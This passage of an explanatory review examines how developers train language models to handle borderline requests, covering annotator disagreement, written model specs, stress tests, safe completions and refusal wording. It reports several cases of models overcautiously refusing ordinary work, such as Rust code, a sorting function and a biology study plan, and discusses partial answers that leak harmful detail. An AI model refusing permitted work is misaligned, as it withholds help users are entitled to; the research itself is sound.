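| Confidence when wrong, hateful/offensive disputes | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the labels afterwards. But they measured accuracy against the majority vote of three people, which is unreliable on disputed posts. If the population splits 60/40 between two labels, a classifier that always gave the more popular one would match the panel's majority on only 60% of the split votes. An accuracy of 58% is therefore not a serious failure, and soft labels can do little to raise it. The lower confidence is an advantage if the developer uses it to send doubtful cases to a person.

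Soft labels also require asking annotators a clear question. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators of general preference data often disagreed about refusals, including when both responses were refusals. A 60/40 split over which of two refusals is better gives no information about whether the model should refuse.

### Other ways to handle a disputed request

Modelling annotators individually keeps the most information and lets a developer choose later how much weight to give each group. Averaging the outputs, as Muhumuza and colleagues did, gives up much of this advantage. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that the system takes account of anything a group considers harmful. Since their rules can only mark a text as unsafe, adding a group can increase refusals but never reduce them, so a group that finds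 the majority too cautious would have no effect.

Expert adjudication works when the policy has an answer that ordinary annotators missed. For DICES, one expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can settle disputes like those between their psychiatrists, who had already spent 90 minutes calibrating their ratings. They argue that further discussion might only produce conformity, and that it assumes a correct answer that may not exist. Their evidence comes from three people applying a new set of scales, and it concerns what good care is. An adjudicator for safety data usually has a narrower question to answer, which is what the developer's policy requires. Where the policy gives no answer, the adjudicator is in effect making policy case by case, and should record the reason for each decision so that similar cases get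 the same label.

Leaving out disputed requests is sensible if they are garbled. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix could flag such requests, and the researchers removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly for this reason. It works poorly for requests that people understand but disagree about. If the closed-room question is left out, the line on the severity scale stays at 5. The model will still answer or refuse when a user asks that question, but nobody will have decided which it should do. Leaving out every disputed post would also have removed nearly half of HateXplain's training data.

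No published experiment seems to have trained a language model's refusals on these alternatives and compared the results. The closest is an experiment by Ali and colleagues, which used ratings of responses on gender-related topics. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since there were about three individual ratings for each majority label. The experiment also measured toxicity, not refusals. The case for soft labels in refusal training therefore rests on the mathematics and on results from other tasks.

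### When a product needs one answer

One objection is that a product has to give each user a single response, and a model that refuses the closed-room question at random 60% of the time treats identical users differently. On this view, the majority label is at least simple and easy to defend.

The reply is that a developer can keep the disagreement in its data and still choose one behaviour. Jafari and colleagues point out that combining ratings is already a policy choice, because it determines which errors a system makes and who bears the risk. A majority vote sets the threshold for refusing at 50% on every topic. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs H, a wrong refusal costs O, and p is the probability that answering would be wrong. Refusing is better when

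p > O/(O + H)

If wrongly answering a request is as bad as wrongly refusing it, the threshold for refusal is 50% of annotators. If wrongly answering is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, so a request that only 20% of annotators would refuse should still be refused. A developer could reasonably use a threshold near 10% for requests about poisons and a much higher one for profanity.

This calculation treats the share of annotators who chose a label as the probability that the label is right. That makes sense when they disagree about facts, such as how dangerous a mixture is or how likely the user is to misuse the answer. When they disagree about values, the share who hold a view doesn't measure how likely it is to be right, so the developer has to choose a side openly or let different products behave differently.

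Some datasets allow that choice. Ghosh and colleagues let annotators mark ambiguous cases "Needs Caution", which a developer can later treat as safe or unsafe. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, flag ambiguous records of AI agents' actions and provide both strict and lenient labels. A children's education service could train on the strict set and a security company on the lenient one. Keeping every annotator's vote gives developers more freedom, because they can change the threshold without paying for new labels.

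## Writing rules that settle borderline cases

When an expert settles disputed requests one at a time, nobody else can see the policy being made. If the expert writes each decision down as a rule, annotators can apply it to similar requests and critics can object to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a useful test for such a rule. One reader should be able to take a realistic request and write a response that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule, though some borderline cases will still require judgement. The toxic-gas policy described earlier fails this test on the closed-room question, because it doesn't settle how much detail to give.

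### From disputed requests to a rule

After quality checks remove annotators' errors, the developer groups the remaining disputed requests by what people disagree about. These groups often include requests on different topics. For example, a question about mixing cleaning products may raise the same dispute as one about how much pesticide would harm a dog. Two questions about bleach may also belong in different groups.

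Next, the developer has to find the consideration on which the dispute turns. One way is to change a single detail of the request and collect new votes. Suppose 60% of annotators would refuse the closed-room question. If the user adds "I've just spilled both", almost nobody refuses. If "what happens" becomes "how much of each do I need", almost everybody does. The votes then depend on two things, namely what the user is trying to do and how much the answer would help someone produce the gas. The wording of the original question doesn't reveal the first. The second depends on the response, which the developer can control, so it makes a better basis for a rule:

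> Answer questions about the dangers of household products. Name the products to keep apart, the symptoms, and what to do after exposure. Leave out the amounts to mix and any way to strengthen or trap the resulting gas. Refuse if the user states an intention to harm someone.

Most of this rule concerns what a response may contain, which suits the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe.

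The developer then attaches a few decided examples.

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if these products mix in a closed room? | Answer | Symptoms and first aid are enough |
| How much of each would fill a small room with gas? | Leave out the amounts | They would help someone produce the gas |
| What level of fumes is dangerous for my cleaning staff? | Answer, with the exposure limit | This amount protects people |
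| What happens in a closed room if someone is asleep in it? | Undecided | It could describe an accident or a plan |

The third example is there because a hurried annotator might apply the ban on amounts to it. The fourth should go back to the people responsible for the policy, since a vote among annotators would only repeat the original problem.

Examples are most instructive when a single consideration decides the answer. A request for the amount of bleach needed to make a flatmate ill is a poor example because it both states an intention to harm and asks for an amount, so a refusal doesn't show which of the two matters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's latest revision have "overdetermined answers" and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI, however, says it aims to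 keep the number of examples small, often choose hard requests near a decision boundary, and usually show both an acceptable and an unacceptable response.

People who didn't write the rule should then relabel the disputed requests without seeing the earlier votes. They should also relabel any related requests already in the training data, or the old refusals will keep training the model against the new rule. Including some clear cases shows whether the rule causes mistakes on requests that were previously labeled correctly.

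Finally, the developer checks whether agreement has risen, using requests that weren't used to write the rule. If 60% of annotators would refuse a request, two random annotators agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 90% reach the same verdict under the new rule, two random annotators agree 82% of the time. With one pair of votes on each of 100 requests, the margin of error is up to about 10 points, so a rise from 52% to 82% would be obvious but a rise to 58% would not. A second group of annotators should label the same requests under the old policy, because practice alone can raise agreement.

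Annotators can agree on a bad rule. For example, they would agree almost perfectly on how to apply a rule to refuse every request that mentions bleach. The developer therefore also needs to measure how many harmless requests a model following the rule would refuse and how much harmful detail it would give.

If agreement stays low, annotators' explanations can show why. If two annotators cite the same phrase for opposite verdicts, the phrase needs rewriting. Better wording won't help when they understand the rule but think it is wrong. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Clarifying it means favouring someone's understanding of those values.

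No published experiment seems to have tested this whole procedure on refusal data. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's experience that people can often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. But colleagues at one company may agree more easily than annotators who have never met.

### How published policies treat unclear intent

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to assume the best intentions when a request is ambiguous and at least some reasonable readings are acceptable. Someone who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders can lawfully trade shares. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get a list without detailed instructions, but the model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI accepted that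 a thief could misuse the shopkeeper's list, but called this "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and left it to its usage policies, which let it act against the user's account.

Another rule limited how much a user's good intentions could change the answer. When information had both harmful and legitimate uses, the model was to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions or calculations that could increase the risk. For example, it could describe methamphetamine's components and dangers, but not the quantities, temperatures or durations needed to make it, whatever reason the user gave. Together, these rules give roughly the same answer to the closed-room question as the rule above, without requiring the model to guess who is asking.

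OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. According to Mowshowitz, a model given an ambiguous instruction should try to cover every reading, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone "really" wants". These passages are mostly about following a user's wishes faithfully and bear only indirectly on harmful requests. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy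 and practice, and notes that the red-line principles, which rule out the most serious harms, are unchanged.

Because context can settle a borderline case, annotators should have the same context as the model. If the user mentioned a leaking bottle three messages earlier, the closed-room question is easy for a model that has the whole conversation but borderline for an annotator who sees only the last message.

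Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. When intent is unclear, Askell and Carlsmith's main device is to imagine everyone who might send the same words. The formula from the previous section can be applied here by letting p be the share of senders who would misuse the answer. If that share is one in 1,000, refusing is better only if a harmful answer is more than 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That is implausible for a warning about household products but quite plausible for help with growing a dangerous pathogen.

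The two approaches can lead to different answers when a harmless reading is reasonable but rare. Suppose someone asks how to track a car without the driver noticing. A worried parent might ask this, so the instruction to assume the best intentions favours answering, at least in general terms. But if most of the senders imagined in the constitution's exercise are stalkers, the exercise favours refusing.

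### Stress-testing a specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that model specs fail to settle. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three reasoning models (two Claude models and OpenAI's o3) write a user request for each pair that forces a choice between the two. The models also wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user already leans towards one value or the other. One request, for example, asks for a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson, which brings responsible creativity into conflict with moral instruction. Discarding refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 requests.

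Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered them. Asking a model directly for a numerical score tends to give inconsistent results, so the researchers first had Claude 4 Opus write a scale of possible responses to each request, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). An automated step then matched each model's response to a point on the scale. The disagreement on request x among a set of models M is

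D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD({rᵢᵛ : i ∈ M})

where rᵢᵛ is model i's score for value v and SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Six models at 2 and six at 5 would just reach it, and any request that reaches it must have at least two models 3 or more points apart. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

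Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of April 2025 to find out whether disagreement points to faults in a policy. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged every response, and the majority verdict counted. The table covers 1,000 random requests from each group and treats "ambiguous" verdicts as failures.

| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
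|---|---|---|---|
| All generated requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement, all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement, OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues regard the last column as the best sign of a faulty policy. When five models respond in very different ways, a clear policy should accept at least one of the responses. All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least.

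This is good evidence that disagreement helps to find problems, but weaker evidence that the policy causes them. All five models could fail because they share a flaw in training. For instance, they all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between the policy's requirements to be factually accurate and to present any point of view. But OpenAI could equally have trained its models badly on a point its policy already settled. The results are also partly reassuring for OpenAI, since at least one model gave an acceptable response to about 90% of even the most divisive requests.

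#### Gaps in the policy

The researchers read individual cases and found several kinds of gap in the rules. Some requests had a plausible research purpose but carried a risk that wasn't on the policy's list of restricted content. Answering them broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume the best intentions. Other gaps came from vague terms. Two models took opposite sides on whether a company should charge less in poorer regions, and the judges faulted both for not being objective, although it's unclear what an objective answer would be.

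The policy was also too coarse to distinguish good refusals from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, all of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. All of them passed, though only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, compared with about 51% if they had flagged at random at those rates. In one case, a home-school science curriculum left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the omission as a failure of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different readings of the policy and few from oversight.

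#### False refusals

High disagreement also exposed plainly wrong refusals. Claude 4 Opus blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which the researchers attribute to the separate classifier guarding the model. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Three older Claude models wouldn't simply provide a function to sort a list of numbers, because the user wanted it for an assignment.

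The study doesn't give a rate of false refusals, and it has little data on the most dangerous topics because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate those requests. Rewriting the policy would not have corrected most of these mistakes. The Rust request, for example, only sounds dangerous, and any programmer could label it correctly.

A developer can use the judges to tell the two problems apart. If models differ on a request but judges who have read the policy agree, the models need more training examples. If the judges differ too, the policy probably needs a rule.

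### Who interprets the rules, and who writes them

Courts face a similar problem with statutes. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that Luxi He and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI policies adopt canons of interpretation, the conventions courts use when a law is unclear or its provisions conflict. Under one traditional canon, a specific provision prevails over a general one, so a ban on giving amounts would prevail over an instruction to assume the best intentions.

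OpenAI's October 2025 version already contained some conventions of this kind. Higher-authority instructions overrode lower-authority ones, and if two of the highest-level rules conflicted, the model was to "default to inaction". Such conflicts therefore favoured refusal, which a reader who knew only the advice about good intentions might not expect.

Canons reduce the room for judgement but don't remove it, because someone still has to decide which canon applies. Zhang and colleagues also cite Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that human and AI annotators keep considerable discretion even under a detailed policy. With a record of past rulings, annotators can at least use that discretion consistently. When a new ruling contradicts an old one, the policy's owners should reconsider both.

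At OpenAI, those owners are its employees. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from research, safety, legal and other teams approves the result. Revisions often start with a public complaint or an ambiguity that staff notice in testing. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing model specs, and they offer some of their own.

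Developers can also ask the public. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project, gathered input from 1,002 people on the principles a model should follow, and found that different groups prioritized conflicting values. A random sample of that size could measure a 60/40 split on the closed-room question to within about 3 percentage points, but the developer would still have to decide whether 60% is enough to impose a refusal on everyone else. Public input is useful for showing when an AI company's staff hold an unusual view. It probably works best on specific requests and their consequences, since people who endorse both "be helpful" and "prevent harm" may disagree about the fumes.

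### Examples, graders and classifiers

Once a developer has decided how to treat borderline cases, it can apply that decision through labelled examples alone, through written rules used to grade or generate training data, or through a classifier that is given the policy each time it runs.

The best argument for using examples alone is that people can often judge a case well without being able to explain how. A rule includes only the considerations its writers put into words, while labels can also reflect ones they missed. A small number of examples may also be enough, as the experiments with a few hundred look-alikes suggest. But nobody can tell from a dataset exactly where the line between answering and refusing is, and moving it means finding and relabelling every example it affects. Inverse Constitutional AI helps somewhat with the first problem by deriving written principles from preference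 data, which can expose unstated assumptions.

Written rules cover far more cases. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAI's rule-based rewards, in which the developer breaks a policy into small yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains profanity", and ranks the combinations. For the closed-room question, the statements might be "gives amounts to mix", "tells the user to get fresh air" and "accuses the user of bad intentions". A response that gives the fresh-air advice without amounts or accusations would rank first, a bare refusal lower, and anything with amounts last. The scores go directly into the reward, so one rule can shape the model's answers to a huge number of requests.

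Anthropic's constitutional method has the model criticise and revise its own responses using broader principles. AI judgements based on the same principles then guide reinforcement learning. Deliberative alignment teaches the model to reason through the written policy before it answers. Zhang and colleagues credit it with better results on adversarial tests and fewer false refusals.

With all these methods, a developer can change the text and regenerate the data, but the effect is hard to predict from the text alone. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that how well training works depends on whether a principle is phrased positively or negatively and on how abstract it is. The choice of grader also matters. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged about 13 percentage points more responses than o3 under the same policy, so replacing one with the other would change which responses are flagged even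 if the text stayed the same. A single AI grader also repeats its reading across the whole dataset, whereas the scattered mistakes of a panel of human annotators partly cancel out.

The third option is a classifier such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives the policy together with the content it judges. Its great advantage is that developers can apply a new rule the same day they settle it, and products with different policies can share one classifier. Anthropic, by contrast, had to retrain its biology classifier after rewriting the rules. But reading a policy for every request makes each one slower and more expensive, and a classifier that only allows or blocks can't write the careful answer that the closed-room question needs. It also has to interpret the same vague phrases that divided the three judges.

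These options work well together. They can all draw on one written policy, with decided examples to settle what it means. Developers can also use the examples to test any grader or classifier before relying on it. If two graders read the same policy and reach different verdicts on a request, the policy's owners should decide the case and add it to the examples before training on either verdict.

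## Choosing the response to train on

A written rule settles how a model should treat a borderline request, but a person or another model still has to write the response used in training. That response can change which requests the trained model refuses, even when the requests and labels in the training data stay the same. Two developers could both label the flatmate request "refuse" but train on differently worded refusals, and end up with one model that explains how to kill a Python process and another that refuses to.

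### Five responses to one question

For the closed-room question, a developer could train on any of the following.

| Type of response | What the model would write |
|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Sorry, I can't help with that. |
| Refusal with reasons | I can't discuss this, because some mixtures give off toxic gas and someone could use the details to hurt people. |
| General answer | Some mixtures give off toxic gas, which builds up without fresh air. If your eyes sting or you start coughing, get out and call for medical help. |
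| Clarifying question | Have they already mixed? If so, get everyone out of the room first. |
| Full answer with cautions | The name of the gas, how fast it builds up and how much is lethal, with a warning not to try it. |

The household-products rule in the previous section allows the general answer. It rules out the first two responses because they refuse, and the last because the amounts would help someone produce the gas, even with a warning.

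The clarifying question is acceptable here because it comes with the urgent advice and because the user gains nothing by lying. Someone who falsely says that the products have mixed gets first aid instructions. Asking "Are you a chemist?" would be much worse, since a user could get the dangerous details by falsely saying yes.

A model can also say what it doesn't know instead of confidently answering or refusing. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a small model to do this with ambiguous pictures, such as one of unlabelled capsules. The right response points out what the picture leaves unclear, and confident answers and confident refusals both count as mistakes. After training, the model responded this way considerably more often to ambiguous pictures, and its accuracy on clear ones stayed about the same. But the training pictures excluded cases where the user's intent was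 ambiguous, which are harder because a user can lie.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model so that it refuses the same requests but responds with an explanation and constructive alternatives. In training, however, how a model refuses is hard to separate from which requests it refuses.

### How the wording of refusals moves the boundary

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the requests fixed and changed only the responses. They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Most refusals in the original safety data open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then explain why. Kim and Kim used a larger Llama model to rewrite all the refusals in this form and then produce variants. Some variants moved the stock phrase to the middle or the end, and others removed either the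 phrase or the reasons.

They also varied how specific the reasons were. For a request about making counterfeit money, the generic reason was that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, while the specific reason mentioned counterfeiting.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. OKTest is another set of harmless look-alikes, and AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests.

| Response in the safety data | Answered: XSTest | Answered: OKTest | Complied: AdvBench | Complied: MaliciousInstruct |
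|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase alone | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic reasons alone | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing one stock phrase raised the share of XSTest requests that the model answered from 39% to 71%, and naming the request raised it to 80%. Harmful compliance rose by at most 4 percentage points. That increase is uncertain, because when GPT-5.1 judged the same comparison, no difference exceeded 3 points and some were decreases. On four tests that include disguised harmful requests, the model trained on reasons alone complied 20% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the model trained on the stock phrase and reasons. So the model seems to have become better at distinguishing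 harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just refusing less.

The other three models showed the same pattern, as did versions with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The length of the reasons doesn't explain it either. When Kim and Kim cut them to a single sentence, about as long as the stock phrase, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 74% of XSTest.

The wording mattered more as the safety data grew. When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model trained on the stock phrase alone went from answering 48% of XSTest to 16%, while the one trained on reasons alone went from 71% to 70%. A developer who finds that adding refusals increases over-refusal should therefore look at how the refusals begin before discarding any.

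#### Why a stock phrase does damage

Kim and Kim's explanation is that a model can learn from both a request's meaning and its surface wording. If hundreds of harmful requests lead to the same opening words, the easiest pattern to learn is to produce that opening in response to alarming words. Reasons differ from one request to the next, so predicting them requires more attention to meaning. This fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that repetitive refusals partly explain why training on harmful examples leads models to refuse requests that only look harmful.

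To test the explanation, the researchers blanked out one word of a request at a time and measured how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. They then sorted the influential words by hand for 79 XSTest requests. In the model trained on reasons alone, these words were relevant to the request's meaning in 78 cases. In the model trained on the stock phrase and reasons, they were relevant in only 7 cases, merely risky-sounding in 48 and meaningless in 24.

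Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so after "I'm sorry, but I cannot" it can do little except refuse. That would explain why the phrase does less harm at the end of a response. But the model also became overcautious when Kim and Kim replaced the phrase with "Thank you for asking!", which doesn't commit it to refusing. It answered only 44% of XSTest. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it recommended a plumber, whereas the model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty. A model can apparently learn to associate any fixed opening with caution if that opening appears mainly in the safety data.

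In another test, they added the stock phrase only to responses about one word, such as "steal" or "shoot". They did this for five words in four models and asked each model 50 harmless questions per word. In all 20 combinations, the model that had learned to apologise for a word answered the fewest questions containing it, or tied for the fewest. Some of the gaps were only two or three answers out of 50, but the consistency is convincing.

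Rewording the phrase is less reliable than removing it. Training on 15 different phrasings raised Llama's XSTest score from 39% to 55%. It did not help Gemma-2-9B, and Mistral-7B's compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench rose from 1% to 10%.

The experiment resembles the early stages of safety training more than a finished product. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest and complied with 7% of AdvBench, so a full training process can reach a similar balance by other means. The model was meant to refuse every training request, and the test requests were look-alikes with a clear answer, so the results don't show how wording affects dual-use requests.

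Leaving out the refusal can also mislead users. Someone who asks how to blow up a house and reads that it is illegal and dangerous will understand that the model has declined, but with a subtler request, the user may not realise that the model is withholding anything. Putting the refusal after the reasons is a reasonable compromise, although it loses about a third of the gain on XSTest.

### Rewarding safe answers

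OpenAI's safe-completion training goes further by no longer limiting the model to either answering or refusing. In the first stage, described by Yuan and colleagues, a reasoning model is given the safety policy along with each request. It answers directly if the request is harmless, gives general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricts the content, or declines with a brief reason and alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe responses. The model being trained then learns from the remaining responses without seeing the policy, so it has to recall the rules itself.

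Reinforcement learning follows, using the reward that the first section introduced:

r = h × s

where s is the safety score and h is helpfulness. A response can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving good reasons and useful alternatives. Suppose that, for the closed-room question, a plain refusal has s = 1 and h = 0.1, the general answer has s = 1 and h = 0.8, and a full answer with amounts has s = 0.2 and h = 1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, so training favours the general answer.

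Multiplying the scores also means that a more helpful response can earn a higher reward than a safer one. A response with a slight violation (s = 0.9) and high helpfulness (h = 0.95) earns 0.855, more than the perfectly safe general answer. How strictly the model follows the policy therefore depends on how much the safety grader deducts for small violations.

Judging the response works well for dual-use requests because a grader can read the response but can't see the user's intent. o3 treated two phrasings of the question about the pyrotechnic charge differently because it was guessing the intent. A grader that looks for the electrical details would judge those details the same way under either phrasing. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, withheld the figures even when the request read like an engineering exercise. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data,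 and offered to write a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions, and it now depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. For example, the model can now describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. It should still refuse when a user reveals harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

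#### Results

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe responses to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Much of that gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score and a response with safety advice or an alternative scores higher.

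Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. This is better evidence than the automated scores, because OpenAI's automated graders apply much the same standards that the training rewards.

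The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift across the wider set of prompts.

OpenAI has kept using safe completions. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main safety measure is the safe completion rate, the share of difficult conversations in which the model's responses and actions stay within policy. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless and judgemental caveats, so the gain doesn't seem to come from refusing more. The card doesn't separate the effect of safe completions from that of OpenAI's other changes.

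Astra's training also brings back some judgement of the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to apply a more conservative boundary, covering more dual-use topics, for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Flagging relies on evidence beyond the wording of a single request, so it is a much better basis for guessing intent.

### Training a model to separate the readings

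In *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the response itself weighs the intent behind the request. The dataset contains about 16,000 requests, in 44 categories, that sound harmful but aren't. A language model first extracted the people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts and linked them in a graph, which helped keep the new requests varied. One model then used the graph to write a request that was meant to sound dangerous but be harmless. A second model judged whether the request was really unsafe and sent back criticism. The request was kept only if at least one of a pool of other models refused it and a final model confirmed that it was harmless. People checked the 1,100 test requests but not the 15,000 training requests.

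Each training response points out the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and closes with a reminder to be careful. For the closed-room question, the response would distinguish an accident from a deliberate release, give advice for the accident, and explain why the model won't help with a deliberate release.

The researchers trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The general examples were either ordinary instructions or problems with long written-out reasoning. When the general examples included reasoning, the FalseReject responses did too. The table shows the share of acceptable responses.

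| Model and general data | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless), without → with | FalseReject test (harmless), without → with | Sorry-Bench (harmful), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 44.6% → 64.7% | 57.4% → 98.8% | 94.7% → 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 53.3% → 77.5% | 65.5% → 99.2% | 91.8% → 94.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 98.3% → 100% | 97.3% → 100% | 32.9% → 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 97.8% → 99.9% | 96.7% → 100% | 44.4% → 96.7% |

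With ordinary data, the additions reduced over-refusal without making the models less safe. The improvement on OR-Bench-Hard is stronger evidence than the improvement on the FalseReject test, which comes from the same process as the training data. With reasoning data, the models had answered almost everything, including most harmful requests, and the additions corrected that.

These figures probably overstate how well the models respond. Zhang and colleagues count a "safe partial compliance", which engages with a request while avoiding harmful content, as acceptable for both harmless and harmful requests. A model that gave every user a safe partial answer would therefore score 100% in every column, and the reasoning models come close to that. The scores don't show whether a programmer asking how to kill a Python process got a direct answer or a partial one that moralized about killing.

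The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the four-part structure, because no model was trained on the same requests with plain helpful answers. Kim and Kim's results are a reason to be wary of any rigid format, since a model may learn to produce it whenever a request sounds dangerous. It makes sense to use the structure for dual-use requests, which really do have two readings, and to answer surface-dangerous ones plainly. Who writes the responses also matters, since a model may learn differently from its own words than from another model's.

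### Do partial answers leak?

An obvious worry about partial answers is that they still give away something useful. A partial answer is worthwhile only if it keeps more of the benefit than of the harm. To make this precise, let p again be the probability that answering is wrong, O the cost of a wrong refusal and H the cost of a wrong answer. If a partial answer keeps a share a of the benefit and a share b of the harm, the expected values are

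- full answer: (1 − p)O − pH
- partial answer: a(1 − p)O − bpH
- refusal: 0

The partial answer is best when

((1 − a)/(1 − b)) · O/H < p/(1 − p) < (a/b) · O/H

and no such p exists unless a is greater than b. Suppose a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. If the partial answer keeps 80% of the benefit and 10% of the harm, it is the best choice for any p between about 2% and 47%. If it keeps 60% of the harm, the range shrinks to between 5% and 13%.

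Evidence from current models suggests that b is often high. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models. Among responses to the dual-use versions, general answers that stayed on the requested topic were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. When the model turned the dual-use request into a safer task and answered that concretely, only 19% of responses were unsafe.

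Models may give general answers to the riskier requests and answer the milder ones directly, so the 58% doesn't mean that leaving out details makes an answer more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the grading. In a check on one model's responses, Claude's severity scores for dual-use requests differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while people differed from one another by 0.56. But the gap between 58% and 19% is large enough that developers should take it seriously.

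For the closed-room question, the safer task is to explain how to clean a small room without making yourself ill. An answer that covers ventilation, which products to keep apart and what to do about fumes gives an honest user nearly everything they need. A general explanation of which mixtures are worst and why would seem just as cautious, but it would be more useful to a poisoner.

Adding cautions to a full answer protects even less, because the cautions remove nothing from it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on matched protein-design tasks involving harmless proteins, dangerous pathogens and toxins. At the most sensitive level, nine of the 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help, which a count of refusals misses. Some of that help may have been appropriate, since the prompts describe legitimate research.

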